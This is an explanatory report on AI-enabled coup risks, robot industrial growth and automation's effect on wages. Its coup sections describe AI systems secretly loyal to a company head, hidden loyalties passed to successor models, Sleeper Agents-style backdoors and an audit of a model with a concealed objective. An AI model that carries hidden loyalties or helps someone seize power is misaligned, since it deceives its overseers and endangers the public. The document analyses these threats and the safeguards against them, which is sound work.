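Davidson expects a sharp change once machines can replace soldiers completely, because a leader whose soldiers use AI still needs them to obey. The change may be more gradual than he suggests. Ukraine's ground robots still need people to steer, reload and repair them, and those people can also refuse orders.

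### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier. One is singular loyalty, where AI workers or soldiers openly obey one person instead of a law or an institution. In Davidson's simplest example, a US president argues that the army's robots should follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks this would violate the spirit of the Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it, since the people who wrote it never considered robots. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operator judges whether they are lawful. If an army removed the operator and changed nothing else, nobody would make that judgement.

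An AI system is secretly loyal if it appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. The head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this. He could replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him, and order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually into the software of military robots.

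Researchers have built crude versions of a hidden instruction. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, a language model wrote sound code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But reacting to a date is much simpler than serving one person's interests through years of testing, and Davidson and colleagues say such deception is still easy to discover.

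Exclusive access means that a few people have much more powerful AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues illustrate the possible scale with a projection for 2030 in which the largest AI company has computing power equal to 100 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion systems, each comparable to a human expert. That range spans a factor of ten thousand, so the calculation shows only that the number could be very large.

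Rival companies, courts and opposition parties could use similar systems to uncover a plot if they had them, but Davidson and colleagues expect fewer groups to have access over time. Rising costs could force companies to stop competing, a government could merge the remaining projects, and automation could leave a few executives in charge of work that once needed hundreds of researchers.

### Routes to power

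These conditions create four routes that use military AI. Each has a different weak point, so a safeguard against one may do little against another.

| Route | Who could use it | Must the army already be automated? | Main safeguard proposed by Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots openly obey one person | Head of state or senior officer | Yes | Spread command among several people |
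| Robots have a hidden loyalty | Head of an AI company | Yes | Several suppliers, and audits |
| A small group hacks the robots | Anyone with far better hacking tools | Yes | Use the best AI to secure military systems first |
| Someone secretly builds a new force | Head of an AI company or of state | No | Oversight of weapons research and adaptable factories |

In one scenario of a secret build-up, a company automates its own research, then its other work, and becomes enormously rich. It owns factories and general-purpose robots all over the country. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which attack military and government leaders. This scenario depends on very fast technical progress and on officials overlooking what the factories could make.

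Even without robots, a head of state could replace reluctant officials with obedient AI systems, use them to watch opponents and enforce the law selectively, and gradually remove the limits on his power. Davidson points to Venezuela as a democracy that gradually became authoritarian without AI.

A company would face larger technical obstacles than a president in building a robot force loyal to one person. Davidson said on AXRP that a president can demand loyal robots openly, while a company has to hide the loyalty. Someone could run a new test on a stored copy of the model five years later and find it. A general model would also probably not control the weapons directly, so it would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems and keep all of them secretly controllable while military reviewers looked for flaws. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, added that an executive who knows AI can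 hide its loyalties should worry that his own AI is hiding something from him. Davidson was only partly persuaded, because a company might trust its own tests.

### How much of the army, and whose software

A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson suggests that a secretly loyal tenth of a robot force could be enough if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

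That condition is hard to meet. Singh's theory is about soldiers who hesitate because they fear backing the losing side. Robots would hesitate only if somebody had programmed them to, and robots with orders to defend the legislature could outnumber the plotters' robots nine to one. How the software responds to contradictory orders may therefore matter as much as how many robots the plotters control.

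Control also depends on who can change the software after delivery. An army might test a robot thoroughly and then install an update that nobody has tested. If one company supplies the updates for most of the force, a disloyal executive or a hacker could compromise most of the robots through that company alone. If the army installs its own updates, the officials who approve them could do the same.

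Rival forces could still reverse a coup. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson says plotters with more limited drones might briefly hold the capital before the regular army retook it. They would probably need the president's support, or some other claim to legitimacy, to keep the army away. Police forces, regional troops and foreign allies could also resist. Strikes would be a weaker threat if robots could do the strikers' work, and a state that no longer needed its citizens' labour or taxes would have less reason to bargain with them.

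### Robot workers as a reserve army

RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) argues that a country with enough robots to run its economy also has an enormous military reserve. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, says a warehouse robot could move to security work "in an afternoon" after a software update. It compares this to car factories switching to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War.

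The title claims more than the article does. RethinkX concedes that by "army" it means the capacity for one, and that a worker robot would need weapons, protection against damage and secure communications before it could fight. The wartime comparison also fits a slower process, because car factories took months to retool. As evidence that conversion has begun, RethinkX cites armed robot dogs that the US Marines and China's army have tried out. Soldiers had fitted those machines with weapons, so they show that commercial designs can be adapted, but they don't show that a software update is enough.

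Hardware limits matter most in a war against another army. A robot built for flat floors and a nearby charger would do badly on a battlefield full of drones, but a coup takes place in cities, with paved streets and electricity, and often against unarmed people. If a country had ten million worker robots and a plotter could convert one in a thousand, he would have 10,000 machines, equal in number to the soldiers in ten or more battalions. That is too few to defeat a large army but could be enough to occupy government buildings. The reserve-army claim is therefore more convincing for repression at home than for war abroad.

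Such a conversion could be difficult if thousands of companies own the robots, because a government would have to seize them or compel the owners to cooperate. RethinkX itself lists seizure among the unsolved problems. But legal ownership offers little protection if the manufacturer can update every machine remotely, since whoever controls the updates could redirect the robots before their owners noticed. Separate networks, or updates that the owner has to approve on site, would make this harder. Davidson and colleagues want safeguards to depend on what machines could do, so robots that someone could quickly turn into a military force would need protections like those for weapons.

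### Musk and Tesla's "robot army"

On a call with Tesla's investors on 22 October 2025, Elon Musk asked whether he could "just be ousted" after building an "enormous robot army", The Autopian reported. He said he wanted "a strong influence" over that army but not control. He was asking shareholders to approve a pay package that could raise his stake in Tesla from 13 per cent to about a quarter. To receive the full package, he would have to meet targets that included delivering a million Optimus humanoid robots.

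Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) also quotes Musk as saying he should not have so many votes "that I can't be fired if I go insane". He had voiced a similar worry in July, when he spoke of activist shareholders and said he did not want to be "easily ousted" (Fortune, 2025). In context, the "army" was a large number of robot workers, and the dispute was about votes in a company. Shareholders approved the pay package that November.

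The remark is poor evidence that Musk wants a military force, but it shows that shareholders would decide who controls a privately owned one. Tesla's shareholders voted on the question, and the public had no say. Even with a quarter of the votes, Musk could still lose if most other shareholders opposed him. Dismissing him would protect the public only if the board could also cut off his access to the robots' software.

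### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Davidson and colleagues propose training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. But in a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what is legal. A committee that interpreted the law for the machines could use them to seize power, but if the machines followed the text alone, somebody might find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues suggest testing the systems on a huge number of difficult cases, which would reduce the danger but could not cover every crisis.

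Filan objects that machines could enforce the law too well. The American colonies broke British law when they declared independence, and perfectly law-abiding robots would have stopped them. Davidson accepts that automating an army means deciding in advance, as nobody has to today, whom it would support if, for example, California tried to leave the United States.

A simpler rule would ban the use of autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens and leave any domestic insurrection to human soldiers. This would preserve soldiers' power to refuse orders where it matters most. But the country would have to keep enough soldiers for the task, and a leader might evade the rule by claiming that protesters were foreign agents.

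Buying from several companies would help against secret loyalties. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both. This gives much less protection if both suppliers rely on the same AI to design their products, and no protection against a president who makes every supplier openly build in the same loyalty.

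Audits could find some hidden loyalties. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a language model that the researchers had trained to pursue a concealed objective. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could question the model but not inspect its internal workings or training data, did not. Auditors therefore need that kind of access, and a company with something to hide has a strong reason to refuse it. The experiment also used a fairly weak model, while the scenario involves AI more capable than any the auditors have.

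Governments could also limit how many robots one person commands, or require several officers to approve a major order. Either rule slows an army down, and speed is one of the main reasons to automate it. A war scare would create pressure to drop such limits. Davidson and colleagues also propose an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. The switch would need several keyholders, because a plotter who controlled it alone could disable the forces that might stop him.

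One objection to safeguards is that a leader strong enough to stage a coup might remove them first. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that some protections are hard for one side to remove alone, such as the terms of contracts between AI companies and governments.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 tested how much such terms can achieve. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons but did not rule them out permanently. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use and that a supplier should not decide what the military may do.

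On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained limits on the same two uses. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against the company, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. Both rulings were provisional and left the main dispute open.

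The contract terms held in the narrow sense that the Pentagon could not force Anthropic to drop them. But it could punish the company and turn to a competitor. Davidson had said on AXRP that a few competing AI companies might be in a weak position to resist a government's demands. Having several suppliers protects against a disloyal company, but it also makes a company that refuses an order easier to replace. A law requiring every supplier to impose the same conditions would avoid this problem, if the legislature were willing to pass it.

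### Davidson's estimate

Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years at "10% or something" in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), an interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished with a transcript. Without AI, he would have said about 2 per cent. He did not rule out a coup within five years, because automated AI research could speed everything up, but he gave no figure for that period.

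A month later, on AXRP, he again said 10 per cent but gave no time span, and he called the number "very made up". He described a rough calculation with two uncertain steps, each with a probability of about 40 per cent, which gives 16 per cent when multiplied. He added that the figure might need to be higher because a coup could come through either a president or a company. Both estimates cover every kind of AI-enabled coup, including the gradual removal of checks on a president, so his figure for a coup by robot soldiers alone would have to be lower.

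Davidson said he would watch the gap between the leading AI company and its competitors, how much of the military and government is automated, and whether Congress and the courts can see how officials use the most dangerous systems. Published contracts could help track the last two if they stated who may update a military robot's software and whose orders the robot must refuse.

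## Robots that build robots

A president who wants a loyal robot force, or a company that builds one in secret, needs factories, and today's factories need people. That might change in an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves and physical production grows rapidly. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) sets out how this could happen. Forethought, where Davidson works, presents it as a rough note and is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

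Forethought expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, to come first and move faster. Software can learn office work from the documents people leave behind, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. A company with enough chips can also run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but the first million copies of a perfect robot would take years to build.

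### From AI managers to very small machines

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who carry cameras and microphones. Software monitors the whole factory, plans the work and assigns each person's next task. Forethought guesses that this could make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive, while displaced office workers could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives 12, which Forethought rounds to a tenfold rise in physical output. That looks generous, because the threefold gain comes from comparing top firms with average ones, and top firms may owe part of their lead to better machines, which AI direction can't supply. Ten times the output would also require far more steel and electricity.

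In the second stage, robots replace the workers. One factory might make motors, another chips and another the machine tools for both. The whole group could reproduce without human labour, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many of the first robots may be humanoids because most equipment suits human bodies, but Forethought expects other shapes to be more efficient.

In the third stage the machines become very small, because small things are quicker to build. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought takes days or weeks as the limit on how fast the number of robots could double. The animals show that something with a brain can reproduce quickly. But fruit flies produce only more fruit flies, and nobody knows how to make them build other things, such as power stations. An industrial explosion doesn't depend on this stage, since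 output that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in ten years.

### The first doubling time

The robot doubling time is how long the number of robots and other automated machines takes to double. Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. Both estimates assume today's machinery, run by AI that is cheap, plentiful and as good at controlling a robot's movements as people are at controlling their own.

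The first method asks how fast factories could make more factories. A factory worth $1 billion that produced $1 billion of new equipment a year could copy itself in a year. In 2022 US manufacturing had physical capital of $5.4 trillion and value added (sales minus bought-in materials and services) of $2.6 trillion, which gives:

capital ÷ value added per year = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought prints both amounts as billions, but they must be trillions, because American manufacturing employs about 13 million people and $2.6 billion would be only $200 a year for each of them. The ratio doesn't change, because both amounts have the same error.

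Two years may be too short, because complicated factories often take more than a year to build and human labour makes up roughly half of the cost of new equipment. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. Forethought's final estimate is about a year or less. The division also leaves out compounding. If each new machine immediately helped to build others, 2.1 years would shrink to 1.4, or to about 1.8 if a tenth of the machinery wore out each year.

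The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot could earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot does three times as much by working day and night, and twice as much again because AI directs it as well as the most productive people direct themselves:

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 of work a year

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

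Forethought thinks five months is too short. The $100,000 price comes from existing factories, whose owners can spread the cost of construction over, say, ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the number of factories would have to double too, and each robot's share of the construction cost would be about ten times as high. Building a factory in weeks would raise the cost further. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI might then halve it, bringing it back to about a year or less.

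The result is about a year in the note's main text but "a few years" at the end of its appendix. The payback method depends heavily on the factor of six. A robot that worked one eight-hour shift a day at an average worker's pace would need two and a half years to earn $100,000, or five years at half that pace, before any correction for new factories.

The method based on manufacturing capital leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns. In his model, he replaced the workers with robots and chips, put all output into expansion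 and looked for the highest growth rate that all the industries could sustain together. They have to grow at the same rate because a machine industry that grew faster than the steel industry would soon run short of steel.

Binder finds that such an economy could double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If half of its output went to people instead of expansion, it would double every 20 months. Scarcer ore would make little difference, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Growth would be slower at the start, since today's economy has few of the right machines. In his model of a realistic build-out, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in two more.

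Binder and Forethought arrive at similar numbers, but both assume that AI can run all the machines, so their agreement is not evidence that it can.

### From 20,000 robots to 80 million

Suppose 20,000 robots can build more robots, and their number doubles every year. After 12 years, there would be 4,096 times as many, or about 82 million.

Forethought expects the doublings to get faster, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. In most of the industries it lists, the cost halves after production has doubled between one and ten times, and for the economy as a whole the figure is about three. Forethought assumes that halving the cost of robots doubles their growth rate, and it thinks this will happen after every one to five doublings. If it happens after every three, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months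 each, and so on:

3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛) ≈ 5.6 years

The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. Its last row uses the current growth rate of industrial robots, most of which are mechanical arms in factories. Their number rose 9 per cent in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the number doubles in about eight years.

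| First doubling time | Doubling time never changes | Halves after every 5 doublings | Halves after every 3 | Halves after every doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 years | 8 years | 5.6 years | 2 years |
| 2 years | 24 years | 16 years | 11.3 years | 4 years |
| 8 years | 96 years | 64 years | 45 years | 16 years |

Starting at eight years instead of one makes every result eight times as long. Acceleration matters almost as much, cutting 12 years to 5.6 in the middle case. Most of that saving comes late. After the first three years there would be only 160,000 robots, which might not look like an explosion.

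The evidence for acceleration is weakest for the final doublings, which matter most. In the 5.6-year case, the last three take about six weeks each, and the number of factories would have to double just as fast. Under Forethought's own correction, spreading a factory's cost over six weeks instead of ten years makes the factory's share of a robot's price about 80 times as high. Experience curves measure how costs fall, but cheaper robots don't shorten construction steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

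Reaching 80 million robots wouldn't require robots to build robots. Factories already make more motor vehicles than that each year, and Binder points out that a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car. In the scenario *AI 2027*, converted car plants build the first large robot fleets. The result therefore depends most on the assumption that robots can do nearly all the work of making, supplying and repairing robots. If they can't, each doubling also needs more people.

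### Hands and touch

Cotra and Lee disagree about when machines could do all of that work, including mining and chip production. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

One of Lee's reasons is the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it is harder because the robot has to apply the right amount of force.

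The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has a more specific objection. As Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, summarised it, human touch is so complex that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels. Without such recordings, AI systems can't learn dexterity the way chatbots learned language from text. If Brooks is right, more computing power and video won't solve the problem.

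Collier also reported the reply that a robot hand could combine pressure sensors with infrared or other sensors that people don't have. Similarly, a self-driving car's cameras can't do everything a human eye does, but the car also has radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Binder doubts that most work needs such a good hand. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through machines. Robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Binder adds that a machine doesn't have to hold a drill if engineers can fix the drill to its arm.

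These examples are good evidence that crude hardware can do skilled work under a skilled controller. They are weaker evidence against Brooks, because the controller in most of them is a person who has spent a lifetime learning how objects behave when touched. The laundry and box examples are stronger evidence against him because software controls the robot, but both tasks tolerate a clumsy grip.

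Even Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks, though people might first have to redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

### Repairs, know-how and a mine in Chile

Lee seems to put more weight on reliability. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Even after somebody builds a prototype with all the abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million to a billion cheap, durable copies.

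Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour would earn $5,040 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. But if a motor in its elbow wore out every week, as Lee supposes, and each repair cost $6,000, the robot would never pay for itself, however good its software was.

Cotra asked whether, if production of good robots doubled every year, people should simply extrapolate the trend, as they do with solar panels. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs follow a predictable curve once production is under way, but he doesn't think reliability does. Ten years ago Waymo's self-driving cars handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly, and it was very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99 per cent.

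Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. Cotra replies that companies have a reason to train AI on this knowledge, because demand for AI chips exceeds what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can produce. She adds that a more capable AI might also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error.

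The incentive to automate chip factories fully is uncertain. Lee suspects that the factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix the machines. Replacing those people would save wages but might not produce many more chips.

Chips are also only one part of the supply chain. Lee mentions logging, repairing fibre-optic cables on telephone poles and working in crawl spaces. Even if a mine in Chile needs a person for only 1 per cent of its work, somebody has to be in Chile, so he thinks an AI civilisation would need far more than thousands of people, perhaps millions or even hundreds of millions. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these different jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and conversation together.

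An economy could grow enormously even if it always needed some human labour. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short, because workers freed from the other 19 could take it on. With Lee's upper figure of 99 per cent automation, it could grow a hundredfold. Both numbers assume that people can move to the remaining jobs and learn them, which the mine in Chile makes doubtful. Still, Lee's case for lasting human involvement is a stronger objection to the idea of a machine economy that survives human extinction than to the idea of very fast growth with people in it.

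### Robots in use in 2026

By the end of 2025 factories had 5 million industrial robots, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. They installed over 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. IFR had forecast 575,000. It forecasts 806,000 installations for 2029, a rise of about 7 per cent a year from its 2026 figure. Growth is steady, with no sign of the acceleration in Forethought's argument. But these robots mostly don't build one another, so the trend is a poor test of what would happen if they could.

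The number of humanoids is growing much faster, from a tiny base, and market researchers disagree about how many there are. The 2025 counts below come from Fortune (2026), Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* and CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). The 2026 counts come from Counterpoint Research (2026), Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

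| Who counted | Humanoids in 2025 | Humanoids in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | over 13,000 | no figure |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | about 18,000 | nearly 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | no figure | 19,100 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | no figure | over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone |

The researchers may define "humanoid" differently, since some of these robots are child-sized and others have wheels. All of them report rapid growth. Counterpoint counted at least 16,000 more shipments in the third quarter, which brought its total for the year past 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If Counterpoint's forecast of more than 50,000 for the whole year is right, shipments will have tripled in a year. People and ordinary factories are building these robots, so this growth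 rate isn't yet a robot doubling time in Forethought's sense.

Most humanoids don't do the work that an industrial explosion needs. In the first half of 2026, more than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and 19 per cent to service and guiding visitors, according to Counterpoint Research. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and logistics 5 per cent, a total of about 4,000 robots. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* relays a figure from Smart Analytics Global that puts "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70 per cent. Both could be right if "commercial" includes robots that perform at events or greet customers. IDC's count for 2025 is closer to Counterpoint's, with over 85 per cent of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, though IDC (2026) also mentions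 early factory pilots.

ITHome reports that Galbot's robots have moved from a trial to daily operation in pharmacies, and that AgiBot's robots load and unload parts on production lines. But it also quotes a Counterpoint analyst who says factory and warehouse use is generally still at the proof-of-concept stage.

Shipment counts don't measure how much work a robot does. To judge that, buyers would need to know its pace compared with a person's, how long it runs between breakdowns and how often someone has to help it, none of which the counts include. The nearest substitutes are manufacturers' claims. The Chinese company UBTech says its new Walker S3 can work for up to eight hours at a time, swap batteries in 30 seconds and get back to work after a fault in 76 per cent less time than before, according to *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長* (United Daily News, 2026). The last claim is hard to use without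 knowing how long repairs took before or how often the robot fails.

Prices are also hard to interpret. Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)* reports that IDC's average price fell from $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to $29,600 in the first half of 2026. It calls this a fall in unit cost, but the later figure is revenue divided by shipments. Dividing the $440 million in revenue that CGTN reports for all of 2025 by that year's shipments gives about $24,400, so the average seems to have risen since. A changing mix of small and full-size robots could explain both the fall and the rise. Unitree's child-sized G1, for example, sells for around $13,500, according to Binder.

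Production targets far exceed deliveries, especially at Tesla. On 21 October 2026 the company announced that it had started making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in Fremont, California. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. At that rate, Tesla would build nearly as many humanoids in a week as Counterpoint counted worldwide in half a year. iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* stresses that this is a goal, as are the planned annual capacities of a million robots in Fremont and 10 million in Texas. The $20,000 price Musk has mentioned is also unconfirmed.

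Tesla has not said how many Optimus robots it has built, and the first ones go to an internal programme that collects training data, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Musk expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reports that Musk named AI, mechanical reliability and working life as unsolved problems, and that the hands are still the hardest part of the hardware. Lee raised largely the same objections, but they are more convincing from Musk because he wants to sell the robots.

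### What would change their minds

Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities and above all their cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. Shipments that triple in a year may not meet this test, because he means robots that employers can put straight into a growing share of jobs, and robots that perform at trade fairs, for example by dancing, are little evidence of that.

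Binder doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, but one of his claims can be tested. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. That argument would be doubtful if AI took over most office work and robots stayed clumsy for years afterwards.

Cotra wants graphs of how robot hands are improving and how fast manufacturers are building humanoids. She would also ask whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem is cost, which tends to fall with experience. If nobody could build one at any price, Brooks and Lee would have a much better case. She expects general-purpose robot control, such as Google DeepMind's work on robots that cope with small changes around them, to improve noticeably within a couple of years. If it stagnated, she would push back her forecast for the robot route.

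She would also like someone to map what people and machines each do at TSMC and in power generation. If machines don't take over more of that work in the next few years, she will conclude that progress is slower than she thought.

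## Falling wages and missing buyers in an automated economy

Machines that doubled in number every year would make goods plentiful, but they would also replace the labour that most people sell to pay for goods. Writers describe two economic dystopias that could follow, and popular discussion often confuses them. In a wage collapse, production grows very fast while pay falls towards the cost of running a machine that does the same job. In a demand collapse, production shrinks because workers have lost their pay and too few people can buy what the machines make.

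### The wage ceiling

The economist Robin Hanson described a wage collapse in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* and later in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). The mechanism is an ordinary business decision. An employer who can use either a worker or a machine for a task will choose whichever costs less per unit of work, so the worker keeps the job only if

wage per hour ≤ machine's cost per hour × (worker's output per hour ÷ machine's output per hour)

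*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds its model on the same rule. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and handles 10 insurance claims in that time, or $3 a claim. A machine that works at the same pace and costs $5 an hour handles each claim for 50 cents, so the clerk can compete only by accepting $5 an hour. This ceiling on the clerk's wage falls to $2.50 if the machine's speed doubles, and to 50 cents if its cost then drops to $1 an hour. A legal minimum wage doesn't raise the ceiling. With a ceiling of $5 and the US federal minimum of $7.25, the employer buys the machine and the clerk is out of work.

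Pay for a task that machines can't do at all has no ceiling. Hanson pictures human jobs as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. Mass production of cars displaced saddle makers and stable hands, but it raised the pay of machinists and designers, whose remaining tasks had become more valuable. He fears that most human jobs sit at about the same height, so that a small further rise in machine ability would flood them all at once.

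The ceiling on wages also fails if customers want a person. A robot priest may say the same words as a human priest but not provide the same service, and Hanson expects some rich people to keep paying for human servants and entertainers. This demand could support high wages for some workers, but it seems unlikely to employ everyone who now works in an office or a warehouse.

A shortage of machines also raises the ceiling on wages, because a machine's hourly cost depends on what other users will pay for it. If a drug company offers $60 an hour for the machine that handles claims, the insurer has to match that offer or keep the clerk. The clerk could then earn up to $60 an hour. This protection lasts only until producers have made enough machines, so its length depends on the robot doubling time.

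### Hanson's machine economy

Hanson expects growth to accelerate because it has done so before. By his estimates, farming made the human economy double about 250 times as fast as hunting and gathering had, and industry made it double about 60 times faster still, once every 15 years. He infers that another such jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by his own figures of 250 and 60 gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months. Two earlier jumps are also very little evidence that a third will happen.

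The machines in Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* are emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains. Anyone with the hardware could copy a good worker, so competition between copies drives the ems' wages down to roughly the cost of running them. Human wages fall too low for most people to live on, unless there are some tasks the machines still can't do.

Hanson expects the wealth of people who own land, or businesses that build and supply machines, to grow about as fast as the economy. If the economy doubled every month, $1,000 invested at that rate would become about $4.1 million in a year. Hanson concludes that even a small part of this wealth would let humans live comfortably. But someone with no investments would still have nothing at the end of the year, so how people fare depends on how widely they own capital before wages fall, or on whether governments redistribute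 it afterwards.

### Why wages could rise first and collapse later

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, included the wage ceiling in a model of the whole economy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can. In the model, production requires many tasks of differing difficulty, and doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. Machines take over the easy tasks first.

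A small version of the model shows how this works. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Korinek and Jones use, total output is

output = 1 ÷ (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

as long as *a* is below K ÷ (K + L). Beyond that point there are too many workers for the tasks that still need them. Some have to compete with machines, and a worker earns only what a machine earns. In the table there is one worker, and a wage of 1 is what that worker could produce without machines. The numbers of machines are invented for illustration.

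| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 9 machines | Labour share with 9 machines | Wage with 18 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 90% | 3.6 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 62% | 6.5 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 36% | 7.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 |

With nine machines, automation raises the wage until machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks, and then lowers it. When machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, doubling their number more than doubles the wage, because the tasks left to people become scarcer relative to everything else. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Once machines can do every task, building more no longer helps workers. A long rise in wages is therefore poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

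Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the simulations. If some tasks always remain too hard for machines, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages grow with it. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows much faster and wages collapse shortly before automation is complete. Korinek and Suh took those timelines from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 guess about when AGI might arrive, so the simulations are not evidence of when full automation will happen. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a great deal of office work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks, and wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up.

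Korinek and Suh also find that wages could keep growing under full automation if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Slower automation would benefit workers, but the economy would forgo a growing share of output. Limited minerals would hurt wages because growth would stall.

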